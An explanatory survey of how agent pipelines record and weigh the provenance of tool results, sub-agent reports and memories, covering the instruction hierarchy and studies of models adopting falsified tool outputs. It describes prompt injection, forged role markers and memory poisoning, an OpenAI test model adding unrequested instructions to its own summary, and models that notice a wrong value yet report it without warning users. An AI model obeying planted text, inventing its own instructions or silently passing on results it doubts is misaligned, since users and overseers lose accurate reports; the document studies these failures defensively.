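# Source provenance and trust weighting of tool outputs and model-generated text in multi-agent pipelines

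## What an agent reads and where each piece comes from

Source provenance is the record of where a text came from and what it passed through before reaching a reader. Trust weighting is deciding how much to rely on that text. Both matter in AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in a loop. The model writes a step, software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which then writes the next step. Many agents also pass parts of a task to other agents, forming a multi-agent pipeline in which one model's output becomes another model's input.

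An agent may read a customer's request, a web page, a database row, another agent's report, or a note it wrote itself the week before. It should obey some of this text, believe some of it, and do neither with the rest. The agent should judge a source's authority, which is its permission to give the agent instructions, separately from its credibility, which is how likely its factual claims are to be true. A good encyclopedia, for example, is highly credible but has no authority. For either judgment, the agent needs some indication of where the text came from, and the formats in common use provide little.

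### Context, messages and roles

A language model works only from what it learned in training and from its context, which is the text (and sometimes images) that the surrounding software gives it each time it runs. The software first converts the text into tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take at once. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds that limit, the software shortens the history, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave. The user may not know which parts were removed.

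The context consists of messages, each with a role. OpenAI defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program that the model called. OpenAI describes the role as specifying the source of the message, but its definitions are looser than that. The user role is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can send assistant messages that the model never generated. The tool role covers whatever a program returned, regardless of where the program got it. Because the application sets the role, not the model, the role identifies whoever the application listed as the sender, who is often but not always the author of the words.

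The model receives a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's published harmony format, on which it trained its gpt-oss models, shows how such a sequence is laid out. Each message has an opening marker, a header with the role, a second marker that introduces the content, and a closing marker. The markers are themselves tokens (the opening one is number 200006), and each message begins directly after the last. In a worked example, a person asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model reasons that it needs a weather function and calls it, and the function returns "sunny" and a temperature of 20. The question, the model's reasoning, the call and the result form one continuous string with the system message, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the available functions, and the model continues from the end of that string.

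### Tool calls and their results

A model cannot run programs itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. The software around it intercepts the request, runs the function or search, and appends the returned text, called the tool result, to the context. The model then continues. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes this as the basic loop of an agent.

In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out for developers, a tool request has an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, for instance a weather tool with the input "San Francisco, CA". The result repeats the identifier to match the request, and can also include the content ("15 degrees") and an error flag. It is returned in a message with the role "user", whereas OpenAI gives tool results their own role. These fields show which request the text answers and whether the program reported a failure,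 but none is meant to record who wrote the text, on what basis, or whether anyone has checked it. A developer who wants to pass on that information has to write it into the content, where it becomes more text for the model to interpret.

Tool results can make up most of an agent's context. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) measured the final contexts of two agents that search a document collection, excluding the original question, the system instructions and the tool descriptions. Text from the documents made up 85.0% of the tokens in one agent's context and 62.3% in the other's. The rest included the agents' own messages and other tool output. An agent that mostly coordinates other agents would have far more model-written text in its context.

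### Sub-agents, handoffs, summaries and memory stores

A sub-agent is a model that another agent calls to do part of a task and report back. In Anthropic's agent software, the parent agent makes this call through a tool. The sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context, and the parent passes it only a written prompt. The sub-agent may read dozens of files, but according to Anthropic, the intermediate results stay with it and only its final message returns to the parent. This saves room in the parent's context, as intended, but the parent receives a conclusion without the material behind it.

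Anthropic's software scans a sub-agent's final message before the parent reads it. Role labels are tokens like any others, so ordinary text can imitate them. If a line looks like the start of a new conversation turn, the software inserts a backslash to break the resemblance. It also flags some other instruction-like patterns. It never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text, and it doesn't check whether the report is true.

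In a handoff, the second agent takes over the conversation instead of reporting back. A handoff also appears to the model as a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer-service agent that can call a function named transfer_to_refund_agent. By default, the new agent receives the entire conversation so far, but developers can add a filter that removes older messages or tool material. Unfiltered handoffs therefore tend to preserve more of the evidence than sub-agents' reports do.

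Long jobs also need summaries. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens, and then sends out sub-agents to search. The lead agent combines their findings, and a separate citation agent searches the documents for passages the report should cite. Over very long conversations, agents summarise each finished phase of the work and fresh agents continue from there. Anthropic's engineers recommend that sub-agents save certain outputs as files and pass along references to them, to limit what they call the "game of telephone". According to lecture slides from UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first when one summary feeds another. This is a teaching point rather than an experimental result, but a later reader would need those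 details to judge the claim.

A memory store, which can be as simple as a folder, keeps text after a session ends. *Memorix* lists file snapshots, intermediate results and tool outputs among the things that agents leave behind and later reread. Other stores distil conversations into short statements, and they differ considerably in how much they record about where those statements came from. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Supermemory keeps the passage from which it extracted a memory, Mem0 loses the provenance when it updates an entry, and Mastra loses all of it when it rewrites its log of observations. The paper proposes its own system, so its comparison calls for some caution, but anyone can check the design differences it lists.

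### Five origins, and why "tool result" is not one of them

Behind the roles and formats, a passage in an agent's context can have one of five origins:

- A person's instruction, such as a customer's request or a developer's rules.
- An external observation, which is information that originates outside any language model in the pipeline: a sensor reading, or a database row that a clerk typed in.
- A computation, such as a sum, a count of records or the outcome of a software test.
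- The agent's own earlier text, including its reasoning, its plans and its saved notes.
- Another model's text.

The last two are model-generated text. The categories are not always easy to separate. A computation is only as reliable as its inputs, which the model usually writes in a tool call. A web page counts as an external observation even if its publisher used a chatbot to write it, because that chatbot is not part of the pipeline. Many passages also combine categories. When a model summarises a search, the facts may come from outside, but the model selects and words them.

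The list leaves out "tool result" because the term describes how content reaches the agent rather than where it comes from. A tool result can be a thermometer reading, a paragraph that a search service's own language model wrote about ten web pages, a sub-agent's report, or a note that the agent saved to its memory store last month. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling specialist agents as tools when one agent should stay responsible for the answer, and gives a summarising agent as an example. In each case, the agent receives a tool's name and some content. Unless the developer has stated whether a model wrote that content, the agent has to infer it from the name or the style.

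Text of one origin can also arrive by several routes. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), which presents a method for recording how agents use their memories, distinguishes remembered text that appears in a block of system context, a message in the prompt, or a tool result. When a memory system composes an answer from several stored items, the paper's recorder can log the answer and its route without identifying the items it came from.

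### What a provenance record can hold

A provenance record may contain four kinds of information. The source is the person, instrument, program or model that produced the text. The evidence is whatever the claim is based on, such as a document, a database row or a test. The support status is whether anyone has checked the claim against evidence, and with what result. The transmission history covers the stores, summaries and agents the text later passed through, and what happened to it at each step.

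Any of the four can be present without the others. A record may name the exact source but contain no evidence, or list every hop between agents for a claim that nobody checked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, similarly distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The survey adds that showing one text is a transformation of another establishes only its lineage, because the transformation may have introduced a mistake.

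Entries in a record also differ in how they were produced. Wang and colleagues separate entries that the software logs as events happen, those that a person or a model infers afterwards, and those that the agent declares about itself, which they consider the weakest. Software can log that agent A sent a message to agent B, but not that a document supports a claim, because that takes judgment. A model that cites a source for its own sentence is only declaring that the source supports it.

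*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) includes a stored note that nearly covers all four parts. The note has fields for the model that wrote it, its citations and lineage (both empty), and its support status ("unchecked"). Another field gives the basis of the claim as "INFERRED". The names of the basis and lineage fields end in "selfreport", which indicates that their values rest only on the word of whoever wrote the note. The note also includes a checksum, which can reveal whether the wording has changed since the checksum was made, but not whether the wording was right. Integrity labels, which software uses to track whether an untrusted source could have influenced some data, also don't show whether the data is true.

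### The enterprise-plan example

Bronder motivates an experiment with a scenario in which an agent jumps to a conclusion about a customer's subscription, though he did not test that exact scenario. In a longer version, four agents take part, and the last one spends money.

| Step | What anyone knows about the customer's plan | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A research agent reads a half-finished support thread, infers that the customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves a note. | The thread suggests it. Nobody has looked in the billing database. | The log of the run contains both the thread and the inference. The note contains the claim, an identifier, a time and the word "inferred", with no link to the thread. |
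| 2. Four days later a second agent searches the memory store and retrieves the note. | Nothing new. | A tool result with an identifier and a timestamp, in the same format as a database lookup. "Inferred" is still in one field. |
| 3. A third agent summarises the case. | Nothing new. | One line: "Enterprise customer, requests refund." The identifier and "inferred" are gone, and the apparent source is now the third agent. |
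| 4. A fourth agent reads the summary and issues a refund that only enterprise customers can have. | Nothing new about the plan. A refund has certainly gone out. | A row in the payment system with a date, an amount and the reason "enterprise plan". |

The middle column barely changes. All the evidence about the plan is in one unfinished thread, which no agent reads again after the first step. The right-hand column changes every time, and a reader who saw only the latest entry would think the claim was better established at step 4 than at step 1.

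The customer may be on the enterprise plan, in which case the refund is correct, even though the agents paid it on a guess. With a perfect record of the four steps, an investigator could trace the refund back to an unchecked inference, but someone would still have to look up the customer's plan in the billing database.

The agents were not equally able to do so. The second agent saw the word "inferred" and could have run the lookup, but the fourth had no such cue. To recover one, it would have had to get the note's identifier from the third agent's input and then find the log of the original run, because the note did not point to the thread. An agent that later looks up the customer's payments will be even worse off, because it will receive the row from step 4 as a tool result in which the date and amount come from the payment system but the reason comes from the first agent's guess.

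## Authority to give instructions and credibility as evidence

In the refund example, the billing database could have settled which plan the customer was on, but an agent shouldn't take instructions from it. A customer-service agent should act on a customer's request for a refund, within the company's policy. But it shouldn't take the customer's word for being on the enterprise plan, because the customer gets money if the agent believes the claim.

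Authority comes from a source's role in the job and has limits. For example, a customer can request a refund but can't rewrite the refund policy. Credibility varies from claim to claim. The same customer is the best available source on whether they liked the product, but a poor one on what the company's billing records contain. An agent that assigned each source a single level of trust couldn't represent these differences.

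### Four sources

A calculator has high credibility but no authority to give instructions. If it returns 1,240, the agent should use the number. If the output also includes an instruction to delete a file, the agent should ignore the instruction and start to doubt the number, because a calculator normally returns only numbers. Its credibility covers the arithmetic, not the figures the agent entered.

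A mistaken user has authority but low credibility on the point in question. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the 9:40 train to Lyon, and the timetable shows a train at 9:10 and nothing else until noon. The timetable is the better source on departures, but only the user can decide whether to leave earlier or later, so the agent should report the discrepancy and ask. If it booked the 9:10 without asking, it would be right about the timetable but would have made the user's decision for them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

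An anonymous web page has no authority to give instructions, and its credibility depends on what it claims and who might gain from the claim. An agent can use such a page as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere. But many honest pages consist largely of instructions, such as installation guides that list commands to run. If the user asked for a summary of such a guide, the agent should describe the commands without running them. If the user asked the agent to install the program by following the same guide, the agent may run them, because the user has given the guide some authority for that purpose.

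A parent agent can give a sub-agent orders, but the sub-agent's report has no authority over the parent. The report's credibility depends on what the sub-agent read and how well it read it, which the parent often can't see. Reports about permission are harder to handle. If a sub-agent writes "the user has approved the refund", it is making a factual claim that may be true, and the parent may have good grounds to believe it. But the approval has to have come from the user, so the parent should look for the user's own message before spending money.

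### Prompt injection and false data

Prompt injection occurs when an agent obeys text that it should have treated as data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes two ways an outsider can harm an agent through the material it reads. In indirect prompt injection, the outsider plants instructions in a web page or document and the agent carries them out. In malicious data injection, the outsider plants false or harmful data without any instructions, and the agent uses that data in a sensitive operation. The survey's examples include harmful software packages and attacker-supplied values for financial parameters.

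An agent could resist every planted instruction and still be misled by planted data. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent might look up the supplier's account number on a page that someone has altered. The agent would then send the money to the wrong account, even though it obeyed only the user. Training it to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't help, because the altered page contains no instructions.

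False data can also arise without an attacker. In the refund example, the first agent guessed, and nobody tampered with its note. Kim and colleagues' category of memory poisoning covers attackers who write malicious instructions or false knowledge to an agent's memory. An agent that guesses wrong can store the same false knowledge there itself, and a defence designed only to detect attackers would miss it.

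*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) locates such failures by dividing an agent's work into three stages. The agent forms beliefs from what it reads, turns them into intentions, and then needs permission from the host system to act. Credibility matters mainly at the belief stage, and authority at the intention stage, where the agent decides whose goals to pursue. Permission differs from both because it concerns what the agent itself may do. The refund agent formed a poorly supported belief, pursued a legitimate goal, and had permission to pay. This fits the paper's criticism that current systems keep an agent's permissions fixed while the quality of its beliefs varies.

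### The instruction hierarchy

Most current methods for teaching models to rank their sources go back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by researchers at OpenAI. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, where code can do anything on the machine. Conventional operating systems deal with this danger by giving programs different privileges. The paper proposes doing the same for text, so that a model follows the higher-privileged instruction when two conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, then third-party material such as web pages and tool outputs.

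The researchers taught GPT-3.5 the ranking with synthetic examples, using supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers counted any instruction inside a web page or tool output as one to ignore.

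The model's resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules, improved by over 30%, even though the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training data. The training also made the model sometimes refuse or ignore harmless requests. The tests measured what the model obeyed, disclosed or refused, not whether it could tell true data from false.

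In the paper's opening example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. One search result contains an order to email the user's conversation to a stranger, and another gives the score. Both are tool outputs, so both have the lowest rank in the hierarchy. The model should ignore the order and report the score, which means believing a source it must not obey. If the score were wrong, the hierarchy would give the model no reason to doubt it.

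Later work has mostly added detail to the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels, which produces ten possible pairs of conflicting levels instead of three. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The paper's version also accounts for how serious a violation is, on the view that overriding a platform's safety rules is worse than overriding an instruction near the bottom of the ranking. It borrows the "no write up" principle from computer security, under which lower-level material can't alter anything at a higher level. This principle is sensible for commands but would be a mistake for facts, because a timetable at the lowest level should change what the agent believes about the user's train.

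Some of the ranking may also develop without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn it from ordinary training data, because in recorded conversations models nearly always follow the system message and less often follow instructions found elsewhere. If so, a model trained on enough conversations will trust tool output less. This plausibly explains how a habit of obedience could form, but it doesn't establish what the model comes to believe.

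### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec made the ranking a written policy. In May 2024, the order was platform, developer, user, tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule for the lowest level, under which the model must treat instructions in tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text in any message "as information rather than instructions to follow". By October 2025, OpenAI gave no authority to tool messages or to the model's own earlier messages. A user or developer can still give such text authority by telling the model to follow it, as with the installation guide.

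OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the chain of command as a way to decide which instructions apply when they conflict. Each instruction has an authority level. These levels don't indicate accuracy, so a thermometer reading and a forum post have the same rank when both arrive as tool results.

The chain also applies to messages from other agents, and each message's role determines its authority. When a parent agent calls a sub-agent as a tool, the sub-agent's reply is a tool message, which has no authority. After a handoff, the new agent sees the previous agent's words as assistant messages, which also have no authority. But if a developer pastes a sub-agent's report into a user message, the report gets a user's authority even though no user wrote it.

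Denying authority to a model's own earlier text is a useful precaution. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes an OpenAI test in which a model, while summarising its own progress, added instructions that nobody had given it. The precaution gives a later reader a reason to ignore such additions. It doesn't help with an ordinary mistake in the same summary, such as a wrong file name, because the reader will still take it as fact.

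In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to thezvi's line-by-line comparison, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the chain of command stayed fundamentally the same, though the list of risks now has a separate category for manipulation by third parties. The new edition also has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, which Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers the most interesting part for teams that build agents.

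One example from that section comes close to a rule about credibility. A user asks for chicken pad Thai. The user hasn't mentioned any allergies to the model, but it can see an old order confirmation email in which the user noted a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It considers it bad to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. So a tool result with no authority should still change what the model does. But OpenAI objects to adding the note without asking because this fails to respect "contextual integrity", the idea that information from one setting shouldn't flow freely into another. That objection is about privacy, and nothing in the example suggests that the email might be wrong or out of date.

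Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case that seems to come closer still. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must stop under a condition that concerns the bank details. The user's authority isn't in doubt, but where the money should go is a fact that needs checking.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from a similar ranking. Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions count, are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) excludes tool results, documents and search results from this group, and tells Claude to treat instructions in them as information. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, and their replies also count as information.

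Under the constitution, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Neither source has any authority to instruct Claude, and Anthropic is right to ask for different degrees of belief in them. This guidance is easy to apply to a calculator or an anonymous page, but harder to apply to a sub-agent's report or a note from last month, which can look as orderly as a programming tool's output and be based on nothing better than a forum post. The source's reputation is little help in such cases, so Claude would need to know what evidence supported the claim.

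The constitution relies more on judgment than on fixed rules, and Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself. But judging a claim well depends on the information that comes with it. The fourth agent in the refund example had only a one-line summary, and good judgment could not have revealed the guess behind it.

These documents describe intended behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition and that it was exploring new training methods.

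### How software marks a source for the model

A model can follow such rules only if it can distinguish text from different sources. The usual method is to mark each message with the role tokens described earlier and train the model to respond differently to the text after each marker. Improvements such as the 63% gain in the OpenAI experiment therefore depend on both correct markers and effective training.

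Attackers can forge role markers, and applications can assign the wrong role label. *When Context Gets Root* cites ChatInject, an attack that uses forged role templates to make tool output appear more privileged, and Phantom, which causes similar confusion in retrieved documents. Developers can defend against forgeries by altering any text that resembles a marker, as Anthropic's agent software does with sub-agents' reports. This protects the boundary between messages but doesn't correct a label that the application got wrong, and a model that has learned to defer to a role will give more influence to whatever appears under it.

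A simpler method is to use delimiters. A developer puts quotation marks or tags around a document and tells the model that everything between them is data. This works with any model, needs no retraining, and can mark part of a message, whereas a role applies to the whole message. OpenAI's rule about quoted text gives this convention some support. But delimiters are ordinary text, and a document may contain the same characters, so the software has to escape them (rewrite them so that they no longer count as a boundary). The model may also ignore a correctly marked boundary. *When Context Gets Root* describes constraints written into a prompt as neither stable nor guaranteed against hostile text.

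Source embeddings put the mark outside the text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A developer can change the model to combine this embedding with a second list that represents the token's source, and then train the two together. The word "delete" would then be represented by different numbers in a user's request than in a web page. The web page's author can't forge the mark by typing something, because the software assigns it.

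Source embeddings are attractive for this reason, but they require access to the model's internals and further training, so a developer who rents a model from another company can't add them. The software must still identify the source of each token correctly. The model also has to learn to use the source information, and nothing guarantees that its answer will preserve the distinction between sources once it combines information from different tokens.

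Developers have mostly used all three methods to distinguish instructions from data. A web page and a billing record are both data, so even perfect, unforgeable marks would not indicate which is more credible unless someone had chosen to mark credibility too.

### Whether low authority should imply low credibility

Authority and credibility would be easier to manage if one followed from the other, and there is a reasonable argument that a source with low authority should also have low credibility. Tool results have no authority partly because strangers may have written them, and a stranger who could plant an instruction could also plant a false fact. An attacker who can't get an agent to obey "send the money to this account" may do just as well by persuading it that the account belongs to the supplier. On this argument, an agent that ignores instructions in tool results but believes everything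 else in them is still vulnerable, and it would be safer to discount their facts too.

The argument for discounting sources without authority holds for anonymous web pages but not for calculators. An agent that discounted every such source would trust the user's memory of the train times over the timetable, and the customer's account of the subscription over the billing database. It would also have little reason to call tools, since it calls them to find out things that neither it nor the user knows. Nearly all external observations reach an agent through channels with no authority, so it would be most sceptical of the information that could correct its mistakes.

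The argument depends on the premise that strangers may have written the text, and a source's authority is a poor guide to whether they could have. The calculator and the web page have equal authority, but strangers could have written only the page. An agent should discount a claim according to who could have influenced it. Integrity labels in the surrounding software try to track this, but it accounts only for deliberate interference. No stranger had tampered with the note about the enterprise plan, which was doubtful only because nobody had checked it.

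The reverse inference, from high authority to high credibility, is partly right, because people with authority over a matter can sometimes make a statement true by saying it. For example, a user can set a trip's budget by saying it is $500, and a developer can set a refund policy by writing that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval. In such cases, the agent only needs to check that the statement came from that person. But this applies only to matters that are theirs to decide. A user who says a train leaves at 9:40 can be wrong, and a developer's system message can contain last year's prices.

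How much credibility is enough depends on what the agent is about to do. Shi and colleagues propose a formula for this. They multiply the trust in an agent's beliefs, *T_B*, by the trust in its intentions, *T_I*, and divide the product by the risk of the action, *R_P*:

safety margin = (*T_B* × *T_I*) / *R_P*

The margin is the product of the trust values divided by the risk of the action. The agent acts on its own if the margin is above a high threshold and asks a person if it is between that and a lower threshold. Below the lower threshold, the system blocks the action. As an invented example, suppose that trust in the belief about the customer's plan is 0.5, trust in the intention is 0.9, and the thresholds are 1 and 2. The product is 0.45. Greeting the customer as an enterprise subscriber has a risk of 0.1, so the margin is 4.5 and the agent can go ahead. Issuing a refund has a risk of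 0.6, so the margin is 0.75 and the system blocks it. Looking up the plan in the billing database might raise trust in the belief to 0.95. The margin for the refund would then be about 1.4, and a person would decide.

The formula's weak point is its numbers, since nobody has a reliable way to measure trust in a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Its structure is more useful, because multiplying the two kinds of trust prevents an agent with a legitimate goal from acting on a belief with almost no evidence. For example, a legitimate request from the customer doesn't improve the evidence about the plan.

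Trained models may not keep authority and credibility separate. A model that has learned to rank instructions could apply the same ranking to facts and believe the user over a timetable returned by a tool. It could equally have learned from thousands of successful tool calls that tool results are usually right, and so believe a false one. Reading the written rules can't show which happens, so researchers have to give models false tool results and count how often the models repeat them.

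## How much weight models give to tool results

A model that repeats a false tool result has given it some weight, but not necessarily too much. Tools are usually right, and a model that ignored them would make more mistakes overall. Judging whether a model trusts tool results too much therefore requires a standard for how much weight they deserve.

### A standard for correct weighting

Suppose an agent works out an answer, then calls a tool and gets a different one. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy on questions of this kind and *r* the tool's accuracy. Assume that exactly one of the two answers is right, and that the agent and the tool make their mistakes independently. The tool is right and the agent wrong with probability *r*(1 − *a*), and the reverse happens with probability *a*(1 − *r*). The disagreement rules out everything else, so

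P(tool is right) = *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

If an agent is right 85% of the time and the tool is right 95% of the time, the formula gives 0.1425 / 0.185, or 0.77, so the agent should prefer the tool's answer. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.105 / 0.36, or 0.29, so the agent should keep its own answer. The formula gives 0.5 when *r* equals *a*, so the agent should prefer the tool's answer only when *r* is greater than *a*. If the agent is right half the time (*a* = 0.5), the formula reduces to *r*, and the agent's trust in the tool should equal the tool's accuracy.

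The agent can also check again before paying a refund, rather than only choosing which source to believe. There is good reason to do so because, at 0.77, the tool is still wrong in almost one in four disagreements.

The model's errors and the tool's errors are often not independent. A sub-agent may be a copy of the model that called it, and a model may have learned from the same web pages that a search engine returns. Let *c* be the probability that both are wrong. The probability that only the model is wrong is then (1 − *a*) − *c*, and the probability that only the tool is wrong is (1 − *r*) − *c*. If the model's accuracy is 0.85 and the tool's is 0.95, independence implies a *c* of 0.0075. If *c* is really 0.03, the probability that the tool is right when the two disagree rises from 0.77 to 0.86. With the weaker tool, raising *c* from 0.045 to 0.10 lowers that probability from 0.29 to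 0.20.

Shared errors therefore don't change which source the agent should prefer, but they make the formula understate how strongly a disagreement favours the more accurate source. They are a bigger problem when the agent and the tool agree. In the first example, the two are wrong together four times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so a matching answer from the tool is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

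The accuracies also have to be specific to the kind of question. A model may be accurate on geography but unable to answer questions about last week's news, so its average accuracy would be misleading for both. On open-ended questions, the model's answer and the tool's may both be wrong in different ways. The content of a result also helps show whether it is correct. For example, a search result that gives a number as a politician's name is probably wrong, even if the search engine is usually reliable.

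### False results from search, sub-agents and code

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools, altering only the part of each tool result relevant to the answer.

The web search experiment used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Two cruder versions used the number 11, which was the answer to an unrelated question, and an invented name, Teslan Fengrave.

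In the sub-agent test, the user asked for summaries of three documents from a collection of papers and novels. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each document without the source text. In the plausible version, one main claim was false. For example, a summary might say that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In the other version, the researchers added a false claim and kept the true ones.

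The code executor ran the agent's programs on 300 arithmetic problems. The software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor. This factor was between 1.01 and 2 in the plausible version and larger in the cruder one. The software also reversed the sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages over the 14 models.

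| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Adoption, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented name or value) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added false claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger numerical error) |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the plausible false search results. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 83.4% of the false search results and 60.4% of the false calculations, although it solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without help.

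The models gave less weight to results they had reason to doubt. They adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), and false summaries more often for papers published after their training (55.4%) than for older ones (24.0%). With the code executor, they adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign but 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They were also harder to mislead about addition than about logarithms.

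These differences go in the direction the formula recommends, but they are too small. Even on facts that never change, false search results overrode the models' correct answers more than half the time. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search.

Yang and colleagues also tested tasks closer to ordinary use. In one, the agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Average accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, it fell to 19.8% with search and 26.2% with a sub-agent.

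The highest rates came from a reading test, in which a sub-agent read a long document and reported back so that the agent could answer a four-choice question. Agents adopted 94.7% of the false answers, with an override rate of 91.9%. The override rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon after reading a report. The models averaged only 40.3% on these questions without the report, and random guessing among four options would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of questions.

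### The same content from a tool, a user or the context

If models treat a source's authority as a sign of its credibility, they should believe a false claim more readily from a user than from a tool. Yang and colleagues tested this with six models by presenting false content through a tool call, as something the user had found, or under the heading "Context".

| Content | Adoption from a tool | Adoption from the user | Adoption from context |
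|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether models adopted false search results more often from the user or from the tool varied by model. Gemma 4 31B adopted them more often from the user (83.7%) than from the tool (66.0%), as it might if training it to prioritize the user's instructions also made it give more weight to the user's factual claims. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern (74.5% from the user and 81.4% from the tool). Trained source rankings therefore don't seem to carry over consistently to factual claims.

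The result for code is much more striking. Models adopted a wrong number from a code executor in 39.4% of runs, but the override rate fell to 0.2% when a user gave them the same number. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, and they used that ability when the answer came from a user.

The words "tool result" may not have caused the difference, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, tool access and the structure of the interaction varied along with the presentation. In the tool runs, the prompt told the model to use the executor, and the model wrote the program that produced the number. In the other runs, the number appeared in the prompt. The models may have trusted the executor or their own code, or they may have followed the instruction to use the tool and treated the work as done. A test of the label alone would have to hold everything else fixed, as researchers have since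 tried to do with a model's own notes.

Whatever the explanation, a model that catches a wrong number in a chat may still pass it on when working as an agent. Developers who test it by pasting statements into a prompt may therefore think it is much safer than it is.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Agents that adopt false tool results often notice that something is wrong. Nearly every model in Yang and colleagues' study made more calls to the code executor when its output was false, which suggests that the models were trying to resolve a discrepancy.

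The written reasoning of two Qwen models gives more direct evidence. In runs where they adopted a wrong calculation, the smaller model mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the larger one 96.0%, though these figures include minor remarks about rounding and formatting. The smaller model also wrote down the correct value in 73.0% of these runs, and the larger one in 64.2%, but they still reported the wrong one.

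There is less evidence about the other models because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of GPT's and Gemini's reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano's summaries mentioned a conflict in 13.8% of the runs in which it adopted a wrong calculation, and GPT-5.4 mini's in 4.1%. Summaries may omit doubts in the full reasoning, so these figures don't show that the GPT models detected conflicts less often.

Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content warned the user. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted false content, the rate was 1.5%. An agent that is unsure which of two answers is right may reasonably choose the tool's, but if it doesn't mention the disagreement, the user won't know to check.

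A model can express doubt without acting on it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail at the task when it used more hedging language in its first step.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

An agent's accuracy may fall after a false tool result only because the agent lacks a correct one, rather than because the false one misled it. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues added a condition in which the tool returned no evidence. They kept the instructions, available actions and eight-step limit the same, so only the content of the results differed.

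| Task and model | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several Wikipedia pages, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
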